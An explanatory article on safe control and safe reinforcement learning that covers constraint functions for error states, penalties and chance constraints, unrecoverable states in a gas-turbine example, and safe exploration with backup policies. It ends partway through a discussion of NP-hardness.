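# Error States in Safe Control: Specifying Them in Advance and Avoiding Them with Reachability Analysis and Lyapunov Methods

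## What is an error state, and how is one specified in advance?

In control engineering and machine learning, an error state is a condition of a controlled system that its designer rules out before the system starts to operate, such as a car touching a wall, a chemical tank filled above its maximum level, or a drone on the floor when it should be flying. The designer writes these conditions down as a constraint, then looks for a way of acting that never breaks it. Reachability analysis helps with this search by identifying the conditions from which a system can still avoid the error states. Lyapunov methods, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, also help, by using an energy-like function to prove that a system settles where it should. Engineers developed both for ordinary controllers and now apply them to agents that learn.

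*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) uses "error state" for a state that lies inside an obstacle or whose variables are outside their permitted ranges. Much of the literature uses "failure state" instead. For instance, lecture slides from MIT (2022) use "failure set" for the set of all states that a system should never reach.

### States, actions and learning by trial

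A state is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment. For a drone that moves only up and down, two numbers will do: its height and its vertical speed. An action is what the agent does to the system, here the thrust of the motors. The rule that chooses an action in each state is the policy, which control engineers usually call the controller. The dynamics are the law by which the system moves:

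next state = f(state, action, disturbance)

The disturbance stands for every influence that the agent does not choose. It may be a gust of wind or the decision of another driver, and it can also absorb the errors in f itself, since no model of a real machine is exact. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review meant to give control theorists and machine-learning researchers a common vocabulary, start from an equation of this form. Where time runs continuously instead of in steps, f gives the rate at which the state changes, and little else in the set-up differs. (The letters do differ. Control engineers write x and u for state and action, while textbooks such as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, write s and a.)

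Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The agent observes the state, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials, it adjusts its policy to collect as much total reward as it can. Much of the method's appeal is that the agent does not need the function f beforehand, but some of the trials go badly. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that a car exploring in traffic may hit other vehicles and people while it learns.

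Early experimenters dealt with this by making failure harmless. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a learning helicopter with a trained pilot ready to take over, a car that practised power slides on an empty test track, and an aerobatic drone inside a safety net. Such arrangements work for a demonstration but don't transfer well to other settings. A constraint that holds from the first trial would make them unnecessary, provided someone can write it down and the agent can obey it.

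### Turning a set of states into an inequality

Let F be the set of all error states. It usually has infinitely many members, so nobody can list them. The designer instead writes a constraint function l(x), which assigns one number to every state x:

l(x) ≥ 0 where the constraint holds, and l(x) < 0 in an error state.

Only the sign of l decides whether a state belongs to F, and a state where l is zero is still allowed. In collision problems this is less risky than it looks, because the designer normally builds a safety margin into l. Derajić (2026) notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that zero then means the margin is used up, not that the robot is touching anything.

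The standard choice for l is the signed distance to F. Outside F, it is the distance to the nearest error state. Inside F, it is minus the distance to the nearest state outside, so it becomes more negative the deeper the violation. Fisac and colleagues observe that the designer can always use signed distance if the set of allowed states includes its own boundary. That set may otherwise have any shape, including one with holes or several separate pieces. Signed distance also never changes faster than the state moves, a property called Lipschitz continuity that the later mathematics relies on. Its slope is exactly one except at certain points, such as those equally far from two obstacles, so a robot that backs a metre straight away from a wall gains a metre of l.

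Any other function with the right signs describes the same F. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) uses signed distance, while *CrossSafe* (2026) requires only a Lipschitz function that is negative in the error states. The sign convention varies, however. Brunke and colleagues write a satisfied constraint as a number of zero or less.

### A tank, a drone and an obstacle

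The tank in Geibel and Wysotzki's experiments feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances. Its level y must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 in the units of their model, so a suitable constraint function is

l(y) = min(y − 0.25, 0.75 − y).

The minimum gives the distance to the nearer limit. At the starting level of 0.4, the function equals 0.15, the distance to the lower limit. Under the system's dynamics, the next level is the current level plus 0.1 × (inflow − outflow). The agent sets the outflow, and the random inflow is the disturbance.

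A fuller version of the problem also keeps the concentrations of the two substances within bounds, 0.1 to 0.4 for one and 0.6 to 0.9 for the other. Each new limit adds a term to the minimum, and l becomes negative as soon as the state violates any limit. The sign of l still shows whether a limit has been violated, but its size is harder to interpret because a hundredth of tank level isn't comparable to a hundredth of concentration.

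Fisac and colleagues flew a drone between a floor at height 0 and a ceiling at 2.8 metres, so l = min(height, 2.8 − height), the distance to the nearer surface. In their test flight, the drone had to hover at 1.5 metres and then at 0.1 metres, where l is only 0.1. The drone's state also includes its vertical speed, but l does not depend on it.

For a robot that must avoid a round obstacle, l is the distance from the robot to the obstacle's centre, minus the obstacle's radius and any clearance the designer requires. With several obstacles, l is the smallest of these values. If the robot is too large to treat as a point, l is the smallest value over all points of its body. Derajić calls such constraints purely geometric because they depend only on the gap at one instant, not on how fast the robot is going or how well it can brake.

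### What "a priori" means

To specify an error state a priori is to define it before the agent's first trial, using what people already know rather than what the agent later learns. That knowledge might be the position of a floor, an engineer's figure for the pressure a vessel can withstand, or a regulation, such as the rule that a car must keep to its lane.

Sometimes the designer fixes the rule in advance but the values it depends on become known later. Classical analysis fixes l before any computation begins, but in the problem studied in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), the obstacles become known only while the robot is operating, and they keep changing. The designer still specifies that the robot must stay out of the disks, and the agent supplies only their locations.

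No theorem can show whether the designer chose the right error states. If the drone's designer forgets the ceiling, l has one term instead of two, and every later proof is valid but covers only the floor. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a research agenda from a workshop, lists how to define safety suitably for a given application among the key questions of system design. When an error state cannot be written as a formula, researchers train a classifier to supply l, as *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes.

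### Errors, costs and limits on actions

An error state is different from a state that merely has a high cost. Brunke and colleagues formulate the problem with a cost function that describes the task and constraints that describe safety. The agent minimises the cost among the policies that satisfy the constraints. When a constraint is hard, a policy that violates it does not count as a solution, however well it performs otherwise, so the agent cannot trade the constraint for a lower cost.

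Geibel and Wysotzki's example is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to enter the explosion in the same account, at least where human lives are at stake. (Since random influences can make error states impossible to exclude altogether, they go on to limit the probability of reaching one.)

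In the tank example, minimizing cost conflicts with avoiding error states. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, and each step at any other rate adds the square of the difference to the cost. An outflow of 0.9 would therefore increase the cost, but it would not be an error. The policy with the lowest cost holds the outflow at 0.8 throughout. With the experiment's average inflows, this policy raises the level from 0.4 to 0.74 in four steps, which is 0.01 below the limit. The expected inflow over those steps is 6.6, and if the actual inflow exceeds that by more than 0.1, the tank enters an error state.

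The outflow is limited too, and the agent may choose only values between 0.55 and 1.05. This constraint on actions is much easier to obey than a constraint on states, because the agent picks its own actions and the designer can exclude the forbidden ones. The agent influences the level only through the dynamics, and the inflow also affects it, so a permitted action can lead to a forbidden state.

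Limits on actions are also a major reason why constraints on states are hard to satisfy. A drone with unlimited thrust could stop its fall at any height above the floor. A real drone's motors have a maximum thrust, which the designer cannot change by redefining l.

### Three things to know

F specifies which states are errors, but a safety guarantee also requires knowing how the system's state changes over time and what that state is now.

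Fisac and colleagues knew the exact positions of their drone's floor and ceiling. They modelled the motors by placing the drone on a scale and measuring how much lighter it became at different thrusts. To allow for forces the model left out, they at first assumed that these could change the vertical acceleration by no more than 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position. The drone's safety depended on all of this information, because knowing exactly where the floor is does not help a drone that misjudges its own height or has weaker motors than the model predicts. Fisac and colleagues regard dependence on the model as a basic limitation of every model-based safety analysis.

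The tank example suggests how much it helps to know the present state. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one kind of policy that could observe the level and another that knew only the time and its own past actions. Past actions give some information about the level, since a tank whose outlet has been kept shut is more likely to be too full. With a permitted failure probability of one in ten, the sum of squared deviations from the ideal outflow over a run averaged 0.02 for the policy that observed the level and 0.062, about three times as much, for the one that did not.

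Most of the theory of safe control takes the current state as given. Brunke and colleagues assume that the agent can measure it, perhaps with some noise, and set aside the problem of estimating it from other signals. Fisac and colleagues assume that it is fully observable. These assumptions are reasonable in a laboratory full of cameras but much harder to satisfy on a road at night.

### Avoiding and settling

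The tank example suggests that, even with all three in hand, an agent should look beyond the next state when it checks whether an action leads to F. An agent trying to stay below the upper limit could open the outlet fully, to 1.05, for the first four steps, which lowers the average peak from 0.74 to a comfortable 0.64. If it then returns to the ideal 0.8, the inflow dwindles and the level drops below 0.25, another error state, by the thirteenth step. Here the agent has time to correct this by reducing the outflow, but in other systems it may not.

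The designer needs to know whether some policy can keep the system out of the error states forever, despite every disturbance in the model. This is a reachability question, and the answer depends on the system's initial state.

A designer will usually also want to know whether the system is stable. In the common sense that goes back to Lyapunov, a system is stable if it stays close to a desired state, and asymptotically stable if it also converges to that state.

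Neither answer implies the other. A drone told to hover at 1.5 metres might strike the floor once on the way and then settle at that height. Another might never touch anything but keep swinging between 0.5 and 2 metres without settling.

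## Is it enough to penalise error states or limit their probability?

After defining F, the designer has to include it in the learning problem, whether by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent enters an error state, limiting the probability that it ever enters one, or excluding every policy that could enter one. The choice matters because the agent tries to learn the best policy for the problem as written, and in some of these versions the best policy still enters error states.

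### Putting a price on errors

A penalty is the easiest of these to add, since it changes only the reward. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns 2 extra points but ends in a collision 1% of the time. With a penalty of 100, collisions subtract 0.01 × 100 = 1 point on average, so the agent takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 1,000, they subtract 10 points, so the agent goes the long way round, as it would with any penalty above 200.

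This calculation requires the 1% figure, which the designer usually doesn't know. Without it, the designer can't tell from a penalty of 100 how often the robot will crash. Geibel and Wysotzki identify this as the drawback of penalties, since the best policy will generally avoid error states but leave an unknown amount of risk.

Some policies also can't be singled out by any penalty. Suppose the designer accepts a collision on 0.3% of trips. The best policy within that limit takes the shortcut on 30% of trips, chosen at random. The agent always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 200 and never takes it if the penalty is above 200. At exactly 200, every mixture is equally good. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove a similar result for a problem without randomness. The problem is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a given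 limit. The solution is the x at which sin x equals the limit, but minimising cos x plus a multiple of sin x always gives x = 0 or x = π/2.

Even where a suitable penalty exists, designers tend to find it by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to work with half of its parameters removed, where finding the penalty took seven complete training runs. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty relaxes a safety requirement but looks like routine tuning. They do not object to penalties for mere preferences.

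Penalties have a good theoretical defence. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a deterministic system, one without random disturbances, any large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe, and that this policy is also the best of the safe ones. Roughly, this is because the agent can gain only a limited amount by making an error. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 per step and each later step counts for 0.99 times the one before, so that no policy can collect more than 100. If a bad choice leads to an error within 50 steps, the penalty still counts for at least 0.6 of its full size when the agent makes that choice, so a penalty of 170 outweighs anything the agent could gain.

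In practice the designer rarely has these figures, and Massiani and colleagues concede that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. Choosing a very large penalty to be safe can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems. If random disturbances make every route risky, no penalty can make any of them safe. Raising the penalty only changes which route best balances risk against reward, or makes not setting out the best policy.

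### Turning risk into a sum

In *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, Geibel (2001) proposed limiting the probability of error states directly. He called them "fatal states", and the term "error state" comes from his longer article with Wysotzki, first published in 2005.

In that article error states are terminal, meaning that the episode ends as soon as the agent enters one. The risk of a policy from a starting state x is

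ρ(x) = P(the agent ever enters F, starting from x).

Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate expected sums of rewards or costs, so Geibel and Wysotzki had to show that this probability is such a sum. They add one extra state, to which the system moves at the end of every episode. Moving there from an error state costs 1, and every other transition costs 0. The costs of an episode therefore add up to 1 if it contains an error and to 0 if it does not. A quantity that equals 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has an expected value of q, so

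ρ(x) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …].

The proof requires that the episode end at the first error and that costs be undiscounted. If the episode continued, the sum would count every violation, so one run with twenty violations would count as much as twenty runs with one each. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error 20 steps ahead would count as 0.12 instead of 1, and the sum would understate the risk.

An agent can now learn the risk with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how good each action is in each state. It keeps one estimate for the value, meaning the expected total reward, and another for the risk. The aim is to find the policy with the highest value whose risk is no more than ω, a limit set by the designer. Geibel and Wysotzki combine the two estimates into a single score,

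ξ × value − risk,

and begin with ξ = 0. Only the risk counts at this point, so the agent learns roughly the safest policy available, which shows whether the limit is attainable at all. The algorithm then raises ξ step by step, and the agent relearns its policy each time, until the risk exceeds ω.

When value and risk use the same discount factor, maximising this score gives the same policies as subtracting a penalty of 1/ξ for each error. The method therefore searches for the right penalty, starting from an infinite one and lowering it, but it also estimates the risk at every stage.

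In a small test on a grid of 36 cells, 11 error states line two edges. One goal is right beside them and another is in the far corner. A move does not go as intended with probability 0.21, and the limit on risk is 13%. The policy with the highest value exceeds this limit in two of the 25 cells that are not error states. The safest policy stays within it in all 25 but has a slightly lower average value, 0.442 against 0.46. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two, which also stayed within the limit in all 25 cells.

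### The feed tank experiment

The feed tank was a harder test. At each of an episode's 16 steps, the agent picks one of 21 outflows. The level must stay within its limits for the whole episode with at least a given probability, which control engineers call a joint chance constraint. Limiting the risk of a violation to 1% at each step separately could still allow a risk of up to 16% per episode.

Li and colleagues had already solved the problem in 2002 with a numerical optimisation method that relied on linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. It produced a fixed schedule of outflows. Geibel and Wysotzki compared this method with their two learners, a closed-loop learner that observes the level and an open-loop learner that does not. They trained each learner 10 times and tested every resulting policy in 1,000 further runs. The table gives the sum of squared deviations from the ideal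 outflow, where lower is better.

| Method | Constraint met in 80% of runs | Constraint met in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop learner | 0.0076 | 0.02 |
| Open-loop learner | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Earlier optimisation method | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |

The closed-loop learner did best at both levels, but it had information that the fixed schedule could not use. The open-loop learner is a fairer comparison. It beat the fixed schedule at 80% but lost to it at 90%, so the closed-loop learner's advantage at the stricter level came from observing the tank. Learning can be applied more widely, however, because it needs neither linear dynamics nor a known distribution of inflows.

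Geibel and Wysotzki also tried a method by Neuneier and Mihatsch that treats risk as variability in the agent's total reward. Adjusting how averse the agent was to bad outcomes had no useful effect. The method always found the policy that holds the outflow at the ideal 0.8, whose total reward is the best possible in every run and so has no variance. But this policy overfills the tank at the fourth step in about 30% of runs, which no measure of reward variability can detect because the reward depends only on the outflow.

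The algorithm is a heuristic with no guarantee, and the neural networks that store its estimates may fail to converge, so the designer can only estimate a policy's risk after training. Nothing limits errors during training either. The agent learns about risk by entering error states, which is harmless in a simulated tank. Testing the trained policy still leaves some doubt, because 1,000 runs without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of 0.3%.

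### Budgets for expected cost

The tank problem is an example of a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, which is never negative, and a budget d:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d.

If the cost is the 0 or 1 defined in the proof above, the budget is a limit on risk. But researchers often use other costs. In Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, each violation typically adds 1 to the cost, and the usual budget is 25. A robot that spends 25 steps of every episode inside a hazard is within that budget.

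An average can also hide a few very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25. They also tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and found that the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the policy exceeded the budget even on average. In the ninth, the average cost was 19, but the worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

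Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on one of these tasks, but each time the reward collapsed before the worst episodes came within budget. With simulated walking and running robots that had to stay under a speed limit, several methods kept even the worst episodes within budget and still earned a good reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common, but their experiments can't rule out other differences between the tasks as the explanation.

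*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a suitable cost function can turn a budget back into a limit on probability.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* assigns each of the T + 1 states in an episode a penalty of 1 − δ/(T + 1) if it is an error state and −δ/(T + 1) if it is not. The total penalty is the number of error states visited, minus δ. If its expected value is zero or less, the agent visits at most δ error states per episode on average, so the probability of visiting any is at most δ. The reverse does not hold. For example, a policy that enters error states in one episode out of 100 but stays in them for 20 steps averages 0.2 error states per episode, so it fails the test for δ = 0.05 although its risk is only 1%.

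### Using up the permitted risk

When a designer limits the probability of an error, the optimal policy may use the permitted risk in ways the designer did not intend. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a system that offers two actions. One has zero cost and always leads to an error. The other has a cost of 1 and avoids the error half the time. The designer requires at least a 25% chance of staying safe. Always choosing the second action would give a 50% chance, but the lowest-cost permitted policy picks one of the two at random with equal probability. This halves the average cost by choosing the action that always leads to an error half the time.

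The tank has the same weakness. An error there ends the episode, after which the agent is no longer penalised for deviating from the ideal outflow, so only the limit ω discourages errors. In the grid, by contrast, an error prevents the agent from reaching a goal.

Schmid and colleagues accept this trade where a violation is reversible, such as when an office gets a few degrees too warm. It makes no sense for an aircraft, where the fuel saved by crashing is irrelevant. They propose minimising the cost of the safe runs only. They tested this on a simulated delivery robot that had to arrive safely with a probability of 0.6. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy. Under the new objective, the average cost of a successful run fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

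### Small risks and many episodes

A risk of 0.1% per episode sounds low. Over 1,000 independent episodes, however, the probability of at least one error is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each complete one episode a day would therefore have an error on most days. To keep the probability of any error over 1,000 episodes to 1%, the risk per episode must be about 0.001%. Confirming this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 runs without an error.

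A requirement of zero risk may be impossible to meet in a noisy system. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a cost budget insufficient for hard constraints such as avoiding collisions. They add that in a random environment even the best policy may have some risk from a large share of the states, so they estimate the probability of a violation instead of sorting states into safe and unsafe. In the tank example, a normally distributed inflow has no maximum, so every policy has some chance of overfilling the tank. When the agent also had to control the concentrations, the lowest risk Geibel and Wysotzki reached was 6.2%, though they expected better observations to reduce it.

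A designer can make a hard constraint attainable by assuming a bound on the disturbance, as Fisac and colleagues did for their drone. The guarantee is absolute as long as the bound holds, so the remaining uncertainty is whether it does. For instance, if the designer assumes that normally distributed noise stays within four standard deviations, the noise will exceed that bound about once in 16,000 independent steps.

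### Expected costs and hard constraints in recent work

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that the cost budget should be zero when any cost means a catastrophe, while a positive budget suits costs such as battery use or wear and tear. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that the agent enters an error state with probability zero. With a zero budget, researchers can still use existing algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes.

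A policy trained with a budget of zero may still exceed it. Wagner and colleagues set the budget to zero for their own method and ten others on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Their method completed 99% of episodes without a violation on one of the easier tasks but only 66% on a harder one, in which a simulated car drives to a goal among hazards. The safest method on that harder task reached 89%, but its reward was negative, so it was hardly doing the task. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to costs that occur too rarely to learn from easily, and recommend adding safeguards when the policy goes into use. Raising the budget to 15 for the other methods reduced safety on the easier tasks without much gain in reward.

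Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use reachability analysis to build the constraint into the value function, so that reward counts only when pursuing it would not compromise safety. For systems with finitely many states, they prove under certain assumptions that learning leads to the best policy among those that are safe at all times. They also tested a neural-network version on eleven simulated tasks with an adversarial disturbance. The highest average cost per episode was 0.03, which is close to zero, but the proof does not cover the neural networks.

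Other researchers try to turn a budget into a rule for each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the remaining budget and the remaining time to set a maximum cost for the next action. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the remaining budget part of the state and excludes any action that would leave too little budget to last to the end of the episode. The agent therefore needs to know, before it acts, what will still be possible from the next state. With a budget of zero, it needs to know whether any policy could still avoid F from there.

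## Why can a state that breaks no constraint already be lost?

A driver travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall 2 metres away can no longer prevent a crash, because a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop. But the car has not yet broken a constraint. If the constraint function l is the distance to the wall, it still equals 2. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, uses a car like this to introduce unrecoverable states, which break no constraint but from which no policy can guarantee avoiding an error state.

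The designer specifies F but not the unrecoverable states, which depend on both F and the dynamics. At 50 km/h the same car needs only 12 metres to stop, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At a standstill, it can avoid the wall from any distance. The set of unrecoverable states can also have a very different shape from F. In another of LaValle's examples, a small aeroplane flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. The error states are collisions with the rock, but the plane may be lost as soon as it enters the cave, or earlier, once it can no longer turn away from the entrance.

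Researchers have given such states different names. In robotics, they are called "inevitable collision states", and the paper *Inevitable collision states* defines them for obstacles that may be moving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls them "irrecoverable". *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls them "unviable" and uses "safe" for any state that is not a failure, so a state it calls safe can already be lost.

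### Fatal, supercritical, critical and safe

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) aims to let an agent learn on industrial plants without damaging them. It first defines a transition, a single step from one state to the next, as fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ. It then sorts actions and states as follows, where "may" means with probability above zero.

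| Class | Actions | States |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | May cause a fatal transition | (not used) |
| Supercritical | May lead to a supercritical state | No policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs |
| Critical | May lead to a critical state, but are neither fatal nor supercritical | Not supercritical, but at least one action is fatal or supercritical |
| Safe | None of the above | Neither critical nor supercritical |

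"Supercritical" thus means unrecoverable. A critical state is still recoverable, but one wrong action there can make recovery impossible. The safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid error states forever, so it includes the critical states as well as those that Hans and colleagues call safe.

### A turbine that seems to be running well

Hans and colleagues tested their ideas on a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also cause a humming in the combustion chamber that damages the turbine if it becomes too strong. The state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h. At each step the agent raises f by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or keeps it the same. The humming then changes, and the agent receives a reward:

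new h = max(2fh, f/5)

reward = 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)²

Both formulas use the new fuel level, and the reward also uses the new humming. A transition is fatal if its reward is below −1. The reward depends only on the state the turbine has just reached, so a transition is fatal exactly when it enters an error state, and l = reward + 1 is a suitable constraint function.

Each step multiplies the humming by 2f, where f is the fuel level, as long as the result stays above the minimum of f/5. The humming therefore grows when f is above 0.5 and shrinks when it is below. Hans and colleagues remark that many states with a good reward are supercritical. They give no worked example, but their equations are simple enough to work one out by hand.

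Suppose the fuel level is 0.9 and the humming is 3. The reward is 2.92, far above the threshold. The agent now lowers the fuel at every step:

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 5.10 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 8.16 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.24 | −3.60 |

No other policy can save the turbine. Lowering the fuel at every step keeps both the fuel level and the growth in humming as low as possible, so the humming is at least 12.24 after three steps whatever the agent does. A higher fuel level would earn more reward and so allow more humming, but even at 0.95, the highest level the agent can set, the limit is about 10.9.

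The same equations show how much humming the turbine can recover from. At a fuel level of 0.9, the constraint limits humming to about 10.5. To stop the humming from growing, the agent must bring the fuel down to 0.5, and by then the humming has grown at least 9.80-fold. The limit at 0.5 is 7.17, so the humming can start no higher than 7.17/9.80, or about 0.73. At a fuel level of 0.9, a turbine with humming between 0.73 and 10.5 is therefore already lost, even though it satisfies the constraint.

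At a fuel level of 0.85 and a humming of 1, the turbine is in a critical state. The agent can save it only by lowering the fuel five times in a row. If the agent keeps the fuel level the same at any of those steps, the turbine becomes unrecoverable.

### How far ahead to look

With a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 0.75, just above the recoverable limit, the reward is 3.23 and the constraint first fails at the eighth reduction in fuel. An agent that checked only five steps ahead would find no violation. Thomas and colleagues assume that every unrecoverable state leads to an error within some fixed number of steps, H. For a car, H is the time it takes to stop. Under this assumption, an agent with a perfect model can recognise every unrecoverable state by looking H steps ahead.

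The penalty on errors also needs to be larger when H is larger, because discounting shrinks later penalties. For a deterministic system with rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty at every step after the error, Thomas and colleagues prove that a penalty above about 0.11 is enough if H is 10. If H is 500, the penalty must be above about 151 for the same proof to apply. When the agent learns its model from data, looking further ahead also makes predictions less reliable, because each one builds on the errors of the one before. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking and running robots, looking 10 steps ahead worked slightly better than looking 5.

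Some systems have no such fixed delay. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They define a dead-end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They trained neural networks on hospital records to estimate the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve. By these estimates, 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, and signs of serious deterioration appeared 4 to 8 hours before doctors intervened. However, it cannot be confirmed from the records that a particular patient was beyond help, because they do not show what an untried treatment would have done.

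A dead-end is also narrower than a supercritical state. If the best treatment saves a patient 99% of the time, the patient's state is supercritical because no treatment can guarantee survival, but it is not a dead-end. The two definitions agree in a deterministic system such as the turbine. Because noise can make every state supercritical, Eisele and colleagues call a state viable if some policy can, with high probability, avoid failure for a limited number of steps.

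### Exploring without a fatal transition

An agent cannot safely learn which states are unrecoverable by entering them. Hans and colleagues therefore give their agent a backup policy, which can bring the turbine from a critical state back to a safe one. They also give it a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward the agent would ever receive if it took a given action and then followed the backup policy. If the estimate is below −1, the agent does not try the action.

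The agent fits the safety function to the rewards it has already seen, using a quadratic formula in fuel and humming, so it can estimate the safety of actions it has never tried. These estimates are reliable only if the formula also holds beyond the explored states. This is plausible for the turbine because the reward falls smoothly as humming rises. The method would be much less reliable for a robot near an unseen cliff, where the reward doesn't change until the robot falls.

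Many plants already have a controller that is safe but inefficient, which can serve as the backup policy. In the turbine experiment, this controller raises the fuel when it is at 0.4 or below and lowers it otherwise. Where no such controller exists, the agent can learn a backup policy from recorded data. Ordinary Q-learning would look for the largest total reward, which might include a fatal transition on the way. Hans and colleagues instead use

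Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[reward, max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is a possible next state and a′ is the agent's next action. Q is now the lowest reward that the agent can guarantee from this point on. One very bad step therefore cannot be offset by many good ones. (Reachability analysis uses an equation of the same kind.)

The agent explores outwards from a safe starting state at level 0. New states that it reaches by an action from level 0 are at level 1, and so on. The agent tries every action it considers safe at one level before moving to the next, and uses the backup policy when it reaches an unknown state. To return to states with untried actions, it plans a path either on a graph of the transitions it has seen or with reinforcement learning on clusters of similar states.

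Hans and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, the agent used the existing controller and the graph. In the second, it learned a backup policy from 324 transitions demonstrated by a teacher and planned its paths with reinforcement learning. Neither run had a fatal transition, and both covered a large part of the states that can be explored safely. The second covered less because its backup policy was weaker and the agent rejected some actions unnecessarily.

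They then used the collected data to train policies for running the turbine, and safe exploration barely reduced the final performance. Dynamic programming reached an average reward of 1.164 with data from the first experiment and 1.132 with data from the second. A neural-network version of Q-learning reached the optimum, 1.166, with both. Holding the fuel at 0.5 gives a reward of 1.00, and the existing controller settles into a cycle that averages about 0.73.

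This was a deterministic simulation with two variables and three actions, and Hans and colleagues left high-dimensional systems and the error in the safety function to future work. García and Fernández add in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that exploring level by level requires storing large amounts of data. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) raise the more basic objection that the agent relies on its best estimate of what an action will do without considering how uncertain that estimate is. They propose a different definition of safety.

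### Always being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel compare a learning agent with a skier who avoids going down into a valley that has no lift back up. Most exploration algorithms rule out such valleys by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which Moldovan and Abbeel define as being able to reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. A helicopter that cannot take off again after a crash violates this assumption. (*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter textbook definition, which requires that every fixed policy eventually settle into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.)

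Their solution is to allow only policies that preserve the way home. The agent starts at a home state s₀ and follows an exploration policy until a random time T, when somebody recalls it. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets back to s₀ after the recall at time T) ≥ δ.

Here δ is the required probability of success, so a higher value is stricter. This probability accounts for random events and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. The agent represents that uncertainty as a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the environment.

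The same return policy has to work across these versions. Suppose the agent knows that one of two paths leads home and the other is a trap, but not which is which. A way home exists, but the agent has only an even chance of choosing it. Averaging the versions into a single model isn't enough, because the average can contain a way home that some versions lack.

Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that, in a random environment, safety is a property of policies, not of states. In an example by Baumann and colleagues, a delivery robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed each time it takes a short route through a crowd. The robot will probably survive if it takes the route once, but probably not if it takes it every day, so labelling the route either safe or unsafe would be wrong for one of these policies.

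### Why exact enforcement is hard

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which most computer scientists expect no fast general method. The proof uses one of these problems, 3SAT. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" can each be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

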